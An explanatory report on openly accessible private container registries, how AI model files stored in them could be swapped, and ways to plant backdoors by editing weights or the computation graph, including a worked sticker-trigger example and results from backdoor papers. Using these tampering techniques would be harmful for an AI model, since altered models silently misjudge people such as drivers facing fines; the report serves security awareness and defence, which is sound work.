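# Exposed private container registries and tampering with AI model files

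## Models, container images and registries

A container registry is a server that stores and distributes container images. A container image is a package of files, including a program and everything it needs, that a computer uses to start a container. Companies use registries to get software from the people who build it to the machines that run it, and they now distribute AI models the same way. Anyone on the internet can use some supposedly private registries without a password, and many of those also accept uploads. A stranger could use such an exposed registry to replace a company's model with an altered one, which the company's own servers would then fetch automatically.

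### One deployment from end to end

A hypothetical company sells traffic cameras to cities. Its engineers train a neural network on labelled photographs until it can tell a driver who is holding a phone from one who isn't. Training produces a list of numbers, called weights, which determine how the network turns a picture into an answer. The engineers save the network's 25 million weights, at four bytes each, and a description of its structure in a single file of about 100 megabytes called detector.onnx.

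The model file needs a program to read it, feed it pictures and return the answers, and that program needs libraries in the right versions. A build server packages all of this into a container image and pushes (uploads) the image to the company's private registry. The cameras' requests go to a cluster, a group of machines that run containers. Kubernetes, an open-source system, manages the cluster and assigns containers to machines. A configuration file specifies the name of the image to use. Each assigned machine pulls (downloads) the image, starts a container from it and loads the weights into memory. The container then labels each picture it receives "phone" or "no phone" and returns the label with a confidence score.

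At rush hour, Kubernetes may start twenty more copies of the container, and each machine that lacks the image pulls it automatically. Quite possibly, nobody opens detector.onnx again between the day the engineers save it and the day its output leads to a fine.

The company is invented, but the setting is based on real ones. In *Silent Sabotage*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser looked at several firms that sell AI surveillance to cities. They found container images for face recognition and "urban behavior management" in registries that those firms had left open.

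### Layers, manifests, digests and tags

Most of what follows turns on how a registry names the things it stores, so it is worth going through slowly.

An image consists of layers, which are stacked sets of file changes. Docker, the best-known container software, builds them from a recipe called a Dockerfile. Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023) explain in *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* that the recipe names an existing base image and then lists commands, and Docker records the changes those commands make to the file system as further layers on top. For the camera image, the bottom layer might be a small Linux system, the next one Python and the serving program, and the top one detector.onnx. To rebuild the file system, the receiving machine applies the layers in order to an empty directory. Where two layers contain a file at the same path, it keeps the file from the upper layer.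 When the engineers retrain the model, the build server needs to upload only the top layer again, which saves a lot of copying.

A short document called the manifest lists the image's settings and layers and identifies each by a digest, a cryptographic hash of its content. The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one byte of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string.

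Here is the camera image in outline. The digests are invented and cut to their first four characters.

```
registry.example.com/traffic/detector:v3  ->  sha256:e3b7...

manifest sha256:e3b7...
   config    sha256:71c0...      4 KB   (start-up settings)
   layer 0   sha256:a41f...     30 MB   (small Linux system)
   layer 1   sha256:08be...    410 MB   (Python, serving program)
   layer 2   sha256:5d92...    100 MB   (detector.onnx)
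```

The notes in brackets are for the human reader. Under the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Manifest Specification*, the standard that registries and container tools share, a manifest entry gives the type of the content, its size and its digest, and need not describe what is inside. (The Open Container Initiative, or OCI, is the industry body that maintains these formats.)

The top line of the example is a reference. *Understanding References in the Open Container Initiative (OCI) Standard*, from ORAS, a project that makes registry tools, divides a reference into a registry, a repository, and a tag or a digest. The registry here is registry.example.com. The repository, traffic/detector, is the named collection where the company keeps successive versions of this image. The tag, v3, is a readable label that points to a manifest. By convention, the newest image in a repository often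 has the tag "latest". If the company builds its image for several kinds of processor, the tag points instead to an index, a manifest that lists other manifests, one for each kind of processor.

A machine that pulls v3 requests that tag from the registry and receives the manifest. It then downloads the layers by digest, hashes each one and compares the result with the digest in the manifest. If a layer was damaged in transit, the comparison fails.

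If someone changes a single weight in detector.onnx, the top layer's digest changes from 5d92 to, say, c60f. The config changes too, because it contains its own list of layer hashes. A manifest for the altered image has to list the new values, so its own digest also changes, perhaps to 19ad. Quarkslab's *Digging into the OCI Image Specification* points out that the hash of a manifest is therefore enough to identify everything in the image, since the manifest contains the hashes of all the rest.

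A machine that pulls an image by its digest, sha256:e3b7, and checks the hashes gets the original model or an error. If it pulls by the tag v3 instead, it gets whatever image the tag points to at that moment, and anyone with permission to push can usually move the tag to a different image. Checking the hashes doesn't detect the change, because the altered image matches its own manifest. A digest also doesn't show who made the content or whether it was sound when they made it, a gap that signatures fill.

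### How the model gets into the container

The camera company built its model into a layer of the application image, which is the simplest arrangement, and people do use it. Oliveira and Fiser found 480 AI-related images, containing 1,453 different models, in the 3,579 registries they examined closely. They found no AI images in 2023, but that survey covered only registries hosted with cloud providers, so some of the increase may come from the wider search. The registries in the sample were also badly secured, so they are a poor guide to how careful companies package their models.

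Baking a model into the same image as the program that serves it gets awkward as models grow, because the program may need a bug fix every week and a language model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. One remedy is to give the model its own image. KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes, calls this a "modelcar". According to KServe's *Serving models with OCI images*, the engineer copies the model files into a very small image and pushes it to a registry. KServe then runs that image as an extra container beside the serving program, which reads the model files through a link. Modelcars began as an experimental feature. KServe's later announcement, which API Evangelist reposted, describes them as stable since version 0.14, and the project has since reached version 0.18 (Spolti, 2026, *Announcing KServe v0.18*). Red Hat's commercial product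 also supports the method, which Red Hat's *Storing models* offers as an alternative to keeping the model in a storage bucket or at a web address.

A modelcar is formally a container image, and besides the model it must include a few utilities that keep the container running and create the link to the model files. The OCI format doesn't require models to be packaged this way. Its manifest can list any kind of file, provided it labels the content as something other than an image, and the result is called an OCI artifact. *KEP-4639*, the Kubernetes design proposal for mounting such content, gives machine learning models as one example. An artifact is stored in the same registry as images and identified by the same kinds of names, tags and digests.

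The format does not specify how to lay out a model inside an artifact, and competing layouts have emerged. ModelPack is a specification developed under the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the organisation that also hosts Kubernetes. *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* (Qi, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) includes the manifest of a small language model packaged this way. It has five layers: two for the weights, and one each for settings, code and documentation. Each layer has its own digest, as in the camera example. The code layer means that a model artifact may contain more than numbers. Docker Model Runner, a tool for running models locally, labelled the same kind of content differently. Any OCI registry could store Docker's packages, but only tools that recognised Docker's labels could use them. Docker Model Runner can now write the ModelPack format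 too, according to CNCF's *Advancing AI Model Interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026).

Kubernetes can load a model from a registry through a feature called an image volume. The configuration of a pod, which is a group of containers that run together, names a registry reference, and Kubernetes pulls the content and mounts it as a folder inside the container. The serving program then reads the weights from that folder as it would any local files. Image volumes arrived as an alpha feature in version 1.31 and reached beta in version 1.33, when they were still off by default because not all container software supported them fully (Kubernetes, 2025). Kubernetes (2026) declared them stable in version 1.36, in April 2026, and listed models among the things to deliver this way. Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod* now lists them as on by default. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-5365*,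 the person who writes the configuration can name the content by tag or by digest, so the choice between a tag such as v3 and a digest such as sha256:e3b7 matters for mounted models just as it does for images.

None of this machinery examines the model. ModelPack's *Model Spec* treats model files as opaque binaries, and the OCI rules forbid storage software from rejecting a manifest merely because it lists a content type the software doesn't recognise. This is sensible design for a registry, but it means that a registry will store a sabotaged detector just as it would a good one.

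Many deployments keep the weights outside the registry. When the serving program starts, it downloads them from an S3 bucket (S3 is Amazon's file storage service, which many others imitate), a web address, a shared disk, or the Hugging Face Hub, the largest public site for sharing models. This was KServe's original method, and KServe says it introduced modelcars because the method was slow with large models. Qi and colleagues are more critical, describing weights moved by improvised scripts, manual copying between buckets and unsecured shared disks. They maintain registry and distribution software themselves, so they probably prefer the registry, and they give no figures on how common each method is.

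What a stranger with upload rights can do depends on which of these methods the company chose. If the weights sit in the registry, whether in a layer of the application image, in a modelcar or in an artifact, the stranger can replace them. If the serving program fetches the weights from a bucket, the registry holds only the program. The stranger can't touch the file in the bucket, but could push a version of the program that downloads a different file or changes the model's answers. In the example configuration that Qi and colleagues give, the serving program and the weights come from two different registries, so someone with write access to one could tamper with only what it holds. Locking down the registry would not prevent tampering at an earlier stage. Their pipeline takes the weights from the Hugging Face Hub before packaging them, so weights altered there would arrive in the registry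 as the official version.

### File formats

The model in the image layer or storage bucket is a file in one of a few formats, and the format affects what an intruder can do with it.

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores a model's weights and its computation graph, which is the sequence of operations the network performs, so that a model trained with one library can run in another. Almost half of the 1,453 models that Oliveira and Fiser recovered were in this format. PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's general method for turning objects into bytes. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file. Hugging Face developed Safetensors largely in response to that problem, and the format stores only arrays of numbers and a short header describing them, with no code. GGUF stores a language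 model's weights, often at reduced precision, in one file with its vocabulary and settings. Programs such as llama.cpp use GGUF files to run models on ordinary computers.

### Theft and alteration

*Exposed Container Registries* (de Oliveira and Fiser, 2023) distinguishes the risks of read and write access to an open registry. Anyone with read access can pull the images and take their contents, which may include source code, database passwords and, for an AI company, the model it paid to train. If an attacker also has write access, they can replace an image with a compromised one, which will run on every system that later pulls it.

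Theft can be very expensive, but it leaves the cameras working as before, and the drivers notice nothing. Alteration changes how the service affects the people who depend on it, and the change lasts until someone discovers it. This report focuses on alteration from here on.

Read access to a registry also helps an attacker tamper with its contents. An intruder who can pull the original image can study it and prepare a version that differs only where they want it to. The attack that Oliveira and Fiser simulated begins with such a pull. An owner could leave a registry open for reading and block uploads, which would rule out this route to tampering but would not prevent theft. The owner would have to set up that block deliberately, because Dahlmanns and colleagues note that the registry software does not restrict writing by default. The private registries they found on the internet also let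 anyone download.

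## How private registries end up open, and how many are

### Open until somebody closes it

A company can run its own registry with a free program that Docker wrote, now called Distribution. Docker gave it to the CNCF in 2019, according to OpenStack's *How to use Private Distribution Registry with Zun*.

The first version of the Docker registry couldn't check passwords. According to Apache's *Authentication server for Docker Registry 2*, administrators who wanted to restrict access typically put a separate web server in front of the registry to require a login. Later versions can check logins themselves, but only if the administrator configures this optional setting. According to an earlier version of the configuration guide, the setting is optional because some registries are pull-only mirrors whose owners may not want logins. A developer deleted that explanation with the comment "No reason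 to detail here" but left the word "optional" in bold, according to the copy of the project's history kept by FrostFS, a storage project.

Distribution's introductory page has no step for creating a user or logging in either. It shows newcomers how to start a registry, push a public image to it and pull the image back. A registry set up this way accepts uploads and downloads from anyone who can reach it.

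In the introductory example, only the newcomer can reach the registry, because everything happens on one computer. Somebody who repeats the steps on a rented cloud server may expose the registry to the internet. By default, Docker opens a container's published port on all of the machine's network addresses, including a public one, so anyone can reach the registry from the moment it starts unless a firewall blocks the port. The company may not notice for years, because its build server pushes images and its cluster pulls them just as they would with a locked registry.

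The developers warn about this in their deployment guide, a copy of which is kept by the Linux project openSUSE. They write that registries should always restrict access unless they run on secure local networks. Restricting access takes more work than starting the registry. The simplest protection is a user name and password, but it doesn't work over an unencrypted connection, according to *Test an insecure registry*, a page from the same openSUSE documentation. So the administrator first has to set up TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, which requires a certificate and usually a domain name. GitLab, whose development platform includes a container registry, mentions the cost of the certificate as a consideration, although free ones exist. It also notes that users can pull images without logging in if the administrator skips the authentication setting.

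In their first scan, Dahlmanns and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany found 8,076 open registries. Of these, 7,593 (94 percent) had no TLS, so their owners would have had to set it up, including a certificate, before they could add a password. The other 483 had TLS but no login, which suggests that this extra work doesn't fully explain why registries are left open.

Some owners deliberately put a registry on the internet so that machines elsewhere can use it. Kubernetes' *Docker registry* shows how to do this for a registry inside a cluster, with or without TLS. It includes a warning in capitals against running the set-up in production, but the stated reason is that the registry loses its contents when its pod dies, not that outsiders could access it.

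### Anonymous users, default passwords and side projects

Other registry products, such as Harbor, Sonatype Nexus and JFrog Artifactory, come with user accounts and permissions. Harbor is an open-source registry, while Nexus and Artifactory store many kinds of software package, including container images. All three can also serve users without an account, and the administrator decides what these anonymous users may do. In Harbor, for instance, anyone can pull from a project that its owner has marked as public.

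Companies have good reasons to allow anonymous access. Aqua Security's 2023 report *Fortune 500 at Risk* notes that they use it to share open-source software with customers and with teams around the world, and that many registries are open by design. Confidential material is exposed when an administrator accidentally gives the anonymous user access to a restricted area, or when a team puts the material in a public one. One startup let anonymous visitors view its software build records, which contained the registry administrator's credentials, so anyone who could read the records could also gain write access to the registry.

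A login also gives little protection if the password is a well-known default. Aqua found 57 registries with critical weaknesses such as default administrator passwords, and 15 of them gave full control to anyone who entered the default.

In two of the four cases that Aqua describes in detail, the affected company blamed the exposure on shadow IT, systems that employees set up outside official channels. At one of these companies, a technology firm among the hundred largest American companies, a developer had opened the environment for a side project, against company policy. Goldman (2023), in *Misconfigured Registries*, quotes Aqua's Assaf Morag, who attributes misconfigurations in general to shadow IT, mistakes, inexperience and a lack of proper controls.

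Renting a registry from a cloud provider avoids some of this. De Oliveira and Fiser explain in *Mining Through Mountains of Information and Risk* that the provider can maintain the server and supplies built-in security features, while a company that hosts its own registry has to configure security by hand. The cloud customer still decides who gets access, though, and can grant it too widely. On Amazon's service, a repository can have a policy that lists who may pull and push, and a customer who enters a wildcard there opens the repository to anyone with an Amazon cloud account. Microsoft's service lets customers switch on anonymous pulling, but not anonymous pushing. Internet-wide scans would probably miss the mistake on Amazon's service, because the server still requires a login, even though any Amazon cloud account is accepted.

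None of the studies discussed here counted how often each of these causes occurs. In their first article, de Oliveira and Fiser say that misconfiguration plays a major role, but that it is difficult to find a single answer.

### Listing, pulling, pushing and deleting

An "open" registry may allow strangers to do some things and refuse others, and the difference matters for tampering.

Listing means asking a registry for the names of its repositories and tags. Docker Hub, Docker's own public registry, offers no complete list, but Dahlmanns and colleagues could request one from each private registry they found. A stranger who could list the camera company's registry would find the model's name, traffic/detector, which they would otherwise have to know or guess before pulling it.

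Pushing can mean adding a new image under a new name or moving an existing tag to a different image. A registry without access control normally allows both. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a criminal could use deletion to hold a company's images to ransom.

A registry that blocks deletions but accepts uploads gives its owner little protection against replacement, because a saboteur can change what machines pull by moving a tag. This combination seems to be common. A sample configuration from July 2024, in FrostFS's copy of the documentation, has both deletion and read-only mode turned off.

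### What the scans counted

Unit 42 published one of the early counts in February 2020. The team found 941 registries using Shodan and Censys, two search engines that catalogue devices connected to the internet. It then sent each registry a few test requests and found that 824 required a login and 117 didn't.

The team tested what those 117 would allow without taking or leaving anything:

- For pulling, it asked for the list of repositories and tags.
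- For pushing, it asked to begin an upload under a random name and cancelled once the registry agreed.
- For deletion, it asked the registry to delete an image that didn't exist and judged from the error whether deletion was possible.

Of the 117 registries, 80 allowed pulling, 92 allowed pushing and 7 allowed deletion. The figure of 80 may be too low because the pull test checked whether a registry listed its images, and a registry can block listing while still allowing downloads by name. At least 55 registries must have passed both the pull and push tests (80 + 92 − 117 = 55). In those 55, a stranger could have downloaded the original image, changed it and put it back.

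The open registries held 2,956 repositories with 15,887 tags. Unit 42 could identify the owners of about a quarter of the registries, and these included research institutes, retailers, news organisations and technology companies.

Readers can easily confuse registries that a stranger can reach with those a stranger can use. The "Hundreds" in the title of Vumetric's *Docker Registries Expose Hundreds of Orgs to Malware, Data Theft* (2020) fits the 941 reachable registries, most of which had a login. Aqua likewise calls a registry "exposed" if an outsider can reach its login page, and treats anonymous access separately.

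In August 2022 the Aachen group ran its own scans, trying the registry's standard port on every address in IPv4, the older of the two internet addressing systems. It found 8,076 open registries on 1 August and 5,656 five days later. The group did not test whether it could upload to them.

Most of the difference between Unit 42's 117 and the 8,076 found two and a half years later probably comes from the methods. Dahlmanns and colleagues note that search engines like Shodan and Censys usually don't cover every deployment. Their own scan also missed some, because it covered a single port and registries can run on any. Unit 42's sources covered more than 300 ports.

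Aqua's 2023 figures are the hardest to use because one company accounts for almost all of the headline number. Aqua Security's press release *Aqua Nautilus Discovers 250 Million Artifacts Exposed via Misconfigured Registries* (2023) reports 250 million artifacts (stored software files or packages of any kind) and 65,600 container images. More than 240 million of the artifacts were in a single artifact registry belonging to the company with the side project. Aqua's researchers learned of that registry's contents through a working key that someone had left in an open container registry.

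Aqua's report and press release give the number of registries only as "thousands". FAUN.dev's *Thousands of misconfigured container and artifact registries expose sensitive credentials* credits Aqua with finding more than 10,000 container registries and 7,000 artifact repositories, but those figures probably count every registry a stranger could reach, including those that required a login. Aqua also reports more than 2,100 artifact registries "with upload permissions", but doesn't explain how it tested this or whether all of them allowed anonymous uploads. Aqua's Mor Weinberger told Goldman that the team had seen anonymous uploads allowed "in more than one instance", which suggests the number was well below 2,100.

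Trend Micro's two studies are by the same two researchers, and their figures are easy to confuse. For the first, in September 2023, they looked at registries that customers had set up themselves on rented cloud machines. They downloaded 20,503 images, totaling 9.31 terabytes, from 197 registries. They took at most the latest three versions of each image (one had 42), so the registries held considerably more than that. The 197 includes only the registries they downloaded from, and the study gives no total for how many were open.

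For the later study, Oliveira and Fiser scanned all public IPv4 addresses and found 8,817 open registries, of which 6,259 (71 percent) appeared to accept uploads. The AI images and models mentioned earlier come from the 3,579 registries they analysed in depth.

| Study | Date | Method | Open registries | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | February 2020 | Lookup in Shodan and Censys, then test requests | 117 (of 941 reachable) | 80 allowed pull, 92 push, 7 delete |
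| Dahlmanns and colleagues, first scan | 1 August 2022 | Own scan of IPv4, one port | 8,076 | 81,570 repositories, counting at most 100 per registry; push not tested |
| Dahlmanns and colleagues, second scan | 6 August 2022 | Same | 5,656 | 77,900 repositories, same limit; push not tested |
| Aqua Security | April 2023 | Search for reachable registries of several brands | No exact total | 250 million artifacts, 65,600 images; over 2,100 artifact registries with upload permission |
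| de Oliveira and Fiser, first Trend Micro study | September 2023 | Download from self-run registries on cloud machines | 197 downloaded | 20,503 images, 9.31 TB; no AI images |
| Oliveira and Fiser, later Trend Micro study | Undated, after 2023 | Own scan of IPv4; push inferred from server responses | 8,817 | 6,259 accepted push; 3,579 analysed; 480 AI images, 1,453 distinct models, almost half ONNX |
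| Independent researcher, as reported by Oliveira and Fiser | Same period | Pushed harmless images | 4,569 | 3,719 accepted the push |

In November 2025 the security firm Flare found 10,456 images with exposed keys on Docker Hub, according to Techzine's *Docker Hub contains treasure trove of 10,000+ images with exposed secrets*. Those images were on a public registry, where anyone is supposed to be able to pull them, so the number doesn't show how many private registries are open.

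### Decoys, mirrors and forgotten servers

Palo Alto Networks, Aqua Security and Trend Micro sell protection against this kind of mistake, so they benefit if it sounds common. Much of the information on the subject comes from companies like these. The Aachen group, a university team, found a number of the same order of magnitude as Trend Micro's, which is somewhat reassuring.

The Aachen scans also suggest that decoys can greatly inflate a registry count. Some 2,400 registries disappeared between 1 and 6 August. All of them had been on networks related to Amazon's cloud, and each contained a single image, called uhttpd. That name appeared 2,596 times in the first scan and not at all in the second. Dahlmanns and colleagues suspect another research project, perhaps a honeypot, which is a decoy that researchers set up to see who attacks it. If they are right, about a third of the registries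 in the first scan were fake, and a team that scanned only once could not have known this from the total. Oliveira and Fiser don't mention removing decoys from their 8,817.

Three tests with different methods put the share of open registries that accept uploads between 70 and 82 percent. Oliveira and Fiser found 71 percent, inferring permission to push from how servers responded to different types of request, without completing an upload. This method can mislead, since a server may agree to start an upload and then reject it because, say, its disk is full. Pushing an image is a more direct check, but most researchers avoid it because it changes a stranger's server. Oliveira and Fiser report that an independent researcher pushed harmless images and succeeded in 3,719 of 4,569 open registries, or 81 percent. They don't name the researcher, so this figure rests on their word. Unit 42's much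 smaller study found 79 percent. One would expect shares this high if most owners had left the registry program at its default settings. Some of the registries that refused uploads may be the pull-only mirrors that the old configuration guide allowed for.

A scan counts servers, and one company may run several. It can also count a registry twice if the address changes between visits. Outsiders also can't be sure that a registry was meant to be private. Oliveira and Fiser call the ones they found "supposedly private", which is a reasonable guess for a server full of a company's own software but a poor one for a mirror of public images. In Aqua's study, one large technology company had opened its artifact registry on purpose, then decided to make users register after Aqua reported a leaked token there.

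The biggest unknown is how many of these registries supply a running service. An altered image does no harm until a machine pulls it, and scanning a registry doesn't reveal who pulls from it. De Oliveira and Fiser noticed that some owners used theirs as a backup, with dozens of old versions of the same product. Others may be forgotten leftovers from a course or demonstration. But Dahlmanns and colleagues found repositories with names like api-payments-gateway_prod, where "prod" presumably stands for production. Unit 42 writes that each registry typically has several clients, all of which become vulnerable if someone tampers with it. That is plausible for a registry in daily use, but the team collected only metadata and had no information about the clients.

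The 480 AI images came from at most 480 registries, or 13 percent of the 3,579 that Oliveira and Fiser analysed, unless the same image turned up in several registries. The true number is probably much lower, because a company with one AI image tends to have others. If 71 percent of those registries accepted uploads, a stranger could have replaced a model in at most about 340 of them. Scaling that up to all 8,817 would be guesswork, since the researchers don't explain how they chose the 3,579.

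It seems likely that several thousand private registries are open at any given time and that most of them accept uploads. In the only sample anyone has examined, at most hundreds of these registries also held an AI model, and nobody knows how many of those models are in use.

### The "Smart City" companies

The open registries of the surveillance companies mentioned earlier are the clearest example of what such a registry can contain. Oliveira and Fiser withhold the companies' names and refer to them all as "Smart City". The companies' products recognise faces, detect traffic violations and analyse crowd behaviour. Their registries held images with both the models and the services that use them, along with the configuration of a traffic inspection model.

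The researchers open the study with a hypothetical scene, "the Smart City incident", to illustrate what an intruder could cause. A driver is fined for using a phone that was in a bag the whole time. Drivers all over the city get similar notices, the ticketing system crashes, and the courts prepare for a wave of appeals. The researchers later carried out their attack in their own mock-up.

Oliveira and Fiser write that somebody spotted the weaknesses before attackers could exploit them, but they don't say how they know. Outsiders usually can't tell whether an image in a registry is the one its owner put there. The owner may not be able to tell either if access logs are missing, which the researchers list as a common fault of registries.

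They also leave out how many companies were involved, whether any city's cameras ran these images, and whether these registries accepted uploads. If the registries were like the others in the study, most accepted uploads.

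## What an intruder can change in a model file

An intruder who has pulled the traffic camera image has detector.onnx on their own computer and can change any part of it. Some changes would break the file, but others would leave it working almost exactly as before.

### The parts of an ONNX file

ONNX's specification describes a model as a graph with some metadata attached. For the traffic camera, the file might look like this in outline:

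```
detector.onnx
  metadata         producer, model version, description, operator sets
  graph
    input          picture: 3 x 224 x 224 numbers
    nodes          Conv -> Relu -> ... -> Gemm -> Softmax
    initializers   25 million weights, in named blocks
    output         scores: 2 numbers ("phone", "no phone")
```

Each node is one step of the calculation. It specifies an operator, such as Conv, which slides small filters across the picture, and lists its inputs and outputs by name. Matching names connect the nodes, so if one node has an output called "edges", a later node can use that result by listing "edges" as an input. The initializers are the weights, and nodes refer to them by name too.

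An intruder who edits a weight changes one number in the calculation. Editing the nodes can add a step, remove one or send a value somewhere else. The input and output entries hold only names, types and shapes, so changing those alone is more likely to cause an error than a wrong answer. Most of the metadata has no effect on the calculation. The author's name, for instance, is optional free text, and an intruder can leave it unchanged so the altered file still carries the company's name. The list of operator sets does affect the calculation, because it fixes which version of each operator the model uses. A program that doesn't support those versions must reject the model.

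### Why the file looks the same afterwards

ONNX files use Protocol Buffers, a general format for exchanging structured data. Oliveira and Fiser point out that the format wasn't designed for AI models and has no built-in protection against tampering. They consider the lack of any check on integrity or origin the most significant security issue in ONNX models.

The ONNX project provides a validation tool, but it only checks whether a file follows the specification. A file still follows the specification after someone changes a weight from 0.13 to 0.31. A person reading the file wouldn't notice the change either, since nobody knows what the 25 million numbers should be. The change alters the file's digest, but this helps only if someone has kept the original digest where the intruder can't replace it.

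Protocol Buffers limits a file to two gigabytes, and a Llama model with eight billion weights needs at least 16, according to mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction*. Models this large keep their weights in separate files, and the main file can record a SHA-1 digest of each as a partial check against tampering. ONNX's *External Data* lists this digest as optional. One pseudonymous tester claims in *ONNX external_data checksum gap* that neither the ONNX checker nor ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running these models, compares the digest with the weights. That claim is unconfirmed, and the tester describes the digest as SHA-256, while the documentation says SHA-1. Whether these programs check the digest may not matter much, because an intruder who can replace the weights can usually also replace the main file and write in a new digest.

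### Four kinds of alteration

Oliveira and Fiser sort the possible alterations into four kinds. They give examples of each, but no measurements.

- **Weights.** A small change could make a face recognition model fail to recognise people under certain conditions.
- **Architecture.** An intruder could add, remove or reorder layers, for example by adding one that reacts only to certain inputs.
- **Inputs and outputs.** An intruder could change how the model scales incoming pictures, so that every later step works on the wrong numbers, or alter the results at the other end.
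- **Pruning.** Engineers prune a network by removing neurons that contribute little, which makes it smaller and faster. An intruder could instead remove neurons that matter for one category, such as a particular type of fraud.

These kinds of change overlap. Because the input and output entries contain so little, an intruder would in practice make the third kind of change by editing the nodes or weights next to them. In the traffic camera's model, swapping two rows of weights in the last layer would make it output "no phone" for every driver it used to label "phone", and vice versa. Pruning, too, is done by changing the weights and the graph.

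It is more useful to distinguish changes by how much of the model's ordinary behaviour they affect. Swapping the labels turns a model that is right 95 percent of the time into one that is right 5 percent of the time, and the city would hear about it within hours. If pruning instead lowers accuracy from 95 to 50 percent on one category that makes up 2 percent of the test pictures, overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points.

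### A toy classifier with one altered weight

A classifier with four weights is enough to show how small the visible effect can be. It receives four yes-or-no facts about each picture, coded as 1 or 0: the driver has a hand raised (*h*), there is a bright rectangle near a hand (*r*), both hands are on the wheel (*w*), and there is a yellow sticker on the windscreen (*s*). It computes

score = 2*h* + 3*r* − 4*w* + 0*s* − 2.5

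and answers "phone" if the score is above zero. A driver with a phone at one ear scores 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the answer is "phone". One who is scratching an ear scores −0.5, and one with both hands on the wheel scores −6.5.

The sticker has a weight of 0 because it is unrelated to phone use. An intruder changes that 0 to 10. For a car without a sticker, the new term is 10 × 0 = 0, so the score does not change. The lowest score the original can give is −6.5, so a car with a sticker now scores at least 3.5, and the classifier labels it "phone" whatever the driver is doing. A weight of −10 would instead guarantee that the driver never gets a fine.

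The engineers test the classifier on 1,000 pictures, one of which shows a sticker. The original gets 950 right, or 95.0 percent. The altered version can differ from the original only on the sticker picture, so it gets at least 949 right, or 94.9 percent. In general, if a fraction *p* of the test pictures contain the feature that triggers the change, accuracy can't fall by more than *p*.

A drop of 0.1 percentage points wouldn't alarm anyone, because at this accuracy the result of a 1,000-picture test has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of pictures alone. If one car in a thousand has such a sticker, about 37 percent of random 1,000-picture test sets (0.999^1000) won't include one. A city that takes a million pictures a day would still photograph about a thousand of these cars daily.

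An engineer who ran the original and altered models on the same pictures would see one answer change, but only if one of the pictures showed a sticker. It is simpler to compare the two files' digests, which anyone who still has the original can do.

The toy model makes the intruder's job unrealistically easy in one respect, because it has a separate input for the sticker. A real network takes pixels as input, and no single weight represents stickers.

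### Backdoors planted in the weights by hand

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. Early researchers planted backdoors by adding pictures with the trigger and a false label to the training data. Someone who finds a finished model in a registry can't use this method.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that an intruder can edit a model's weights, without retraining it, so that it gives a chosen answer to pictures containing a trigger (a small pattern in the corner or a watermark). They disabled neurons one at a time to find those the model could do without, then picked the ones among these that reacted most differently to pictures with and without the trigger. They strengthened the weights leading to these neurons and connected them to the chosen answer. On four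 sets of images (handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday objects and faces), at least 96 percent of pictures with a trigger got the chosen answer, and accuracy on pictures without one fell by at most about three percentage points.

Planting a backdoor manually required 50 to 250 sample pictures but no access to the original training data. It took a few minutes for simple networks and an hour for the face network. In a comparison using pictures of everyday objects, planting a backdoor through the training data took at least 1,000 pictures to work as well as the manual method did with 50.

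Later attacks change even less. According to *BridgeHammer* (2026), an attack called OneFlip can plant a backdoor in some models by flipping one bit of one weight. A 32-bit weight has eight exponent bits, and flipping one of them can multiply the weight by 2, 4, 16, 256 or far more. This sensitivity is also a risk for the attacker, because one unintended flip in an exponent or sign bit can badly disrupt the model, as *ROBBIN* (2026) warns.

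Both papers are about Rowhammer, a way of flipping bits in a running computer's memory by repeatedly accessing the rows next to them. Much of the difficulty is in flipping the right bit without flipping others, a problem that an intruder who can edit the file doesn't have.

### Backdoors built into the graph

An intruder can put a backdoor in a network's architecture as well as in its weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added an extra path from the input picture to a late layer of the network. The path contributes almost nothing until a small checkerboard appears in the picture, and then it sends large numbers to that layer. On a standard test with ten classes, their best altered network scored 80.2 percent on ordinary pictures, against 81.4 percent for an unaltered one. On pictures with the checkerboard, it scored 10 percent,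 the same as guessing.

The researchers then erased all the weights and retrained the network on photographs of celebrities. The backdoor still worked, and in one demonstration the network labelled every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith. They couldn't choose that label in advance, because the retraining determined it. Someone who edits a finished model knows its weights and can therefore choose the label.

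The security company HiddenLayer announced a related technique called ShadowLogic in 2024. In the test closest to the traffic camera, its researchers Ring and Divyanshu (2025, *Persistent Backdoors*) used a model that detects whether a person is in a security camera's picture. Their backdoor makes the model answer "no person" when a red square appears in the top left corner. For comparison, they planted a conventional backdoor in a second model by fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples). They then fine-tuned both models on clean pictures.

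| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures (%) | Trigger success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.77 | 36.16 |
| Backdoor in the graph | 76.77 | 100 |
| Same, after clean fine-tuning | 77.43 | 100 |
| Backdoor planted by fine-tuning | 67.39 | 73.82 |
| Same, after clean fine-tuning | 77.32 | 35.68 |

Ring and Divyanshu write that clean fine-tuning more than halved the conventional backdoor's success. The first row suggests that it removed the backdoor entirely, since even the unaltered model apparently gave the "triggered" answer 36 percent of the time. Fine-tuning did not affect the graph backdoor, which also survived conversion to ONNX and to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for running models fast on its chips.

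In the test, the researchers had ChatGPT write the backdoor into the model's source code and then exported the result, whereas a registry intruder has only the exported file. Their trigger also requires four pixels in the corner of the image to be almost pure red. A camera would hardly ever record a red sticker that way, so an attacker would need to edit the digital image or design a less strict trigger.

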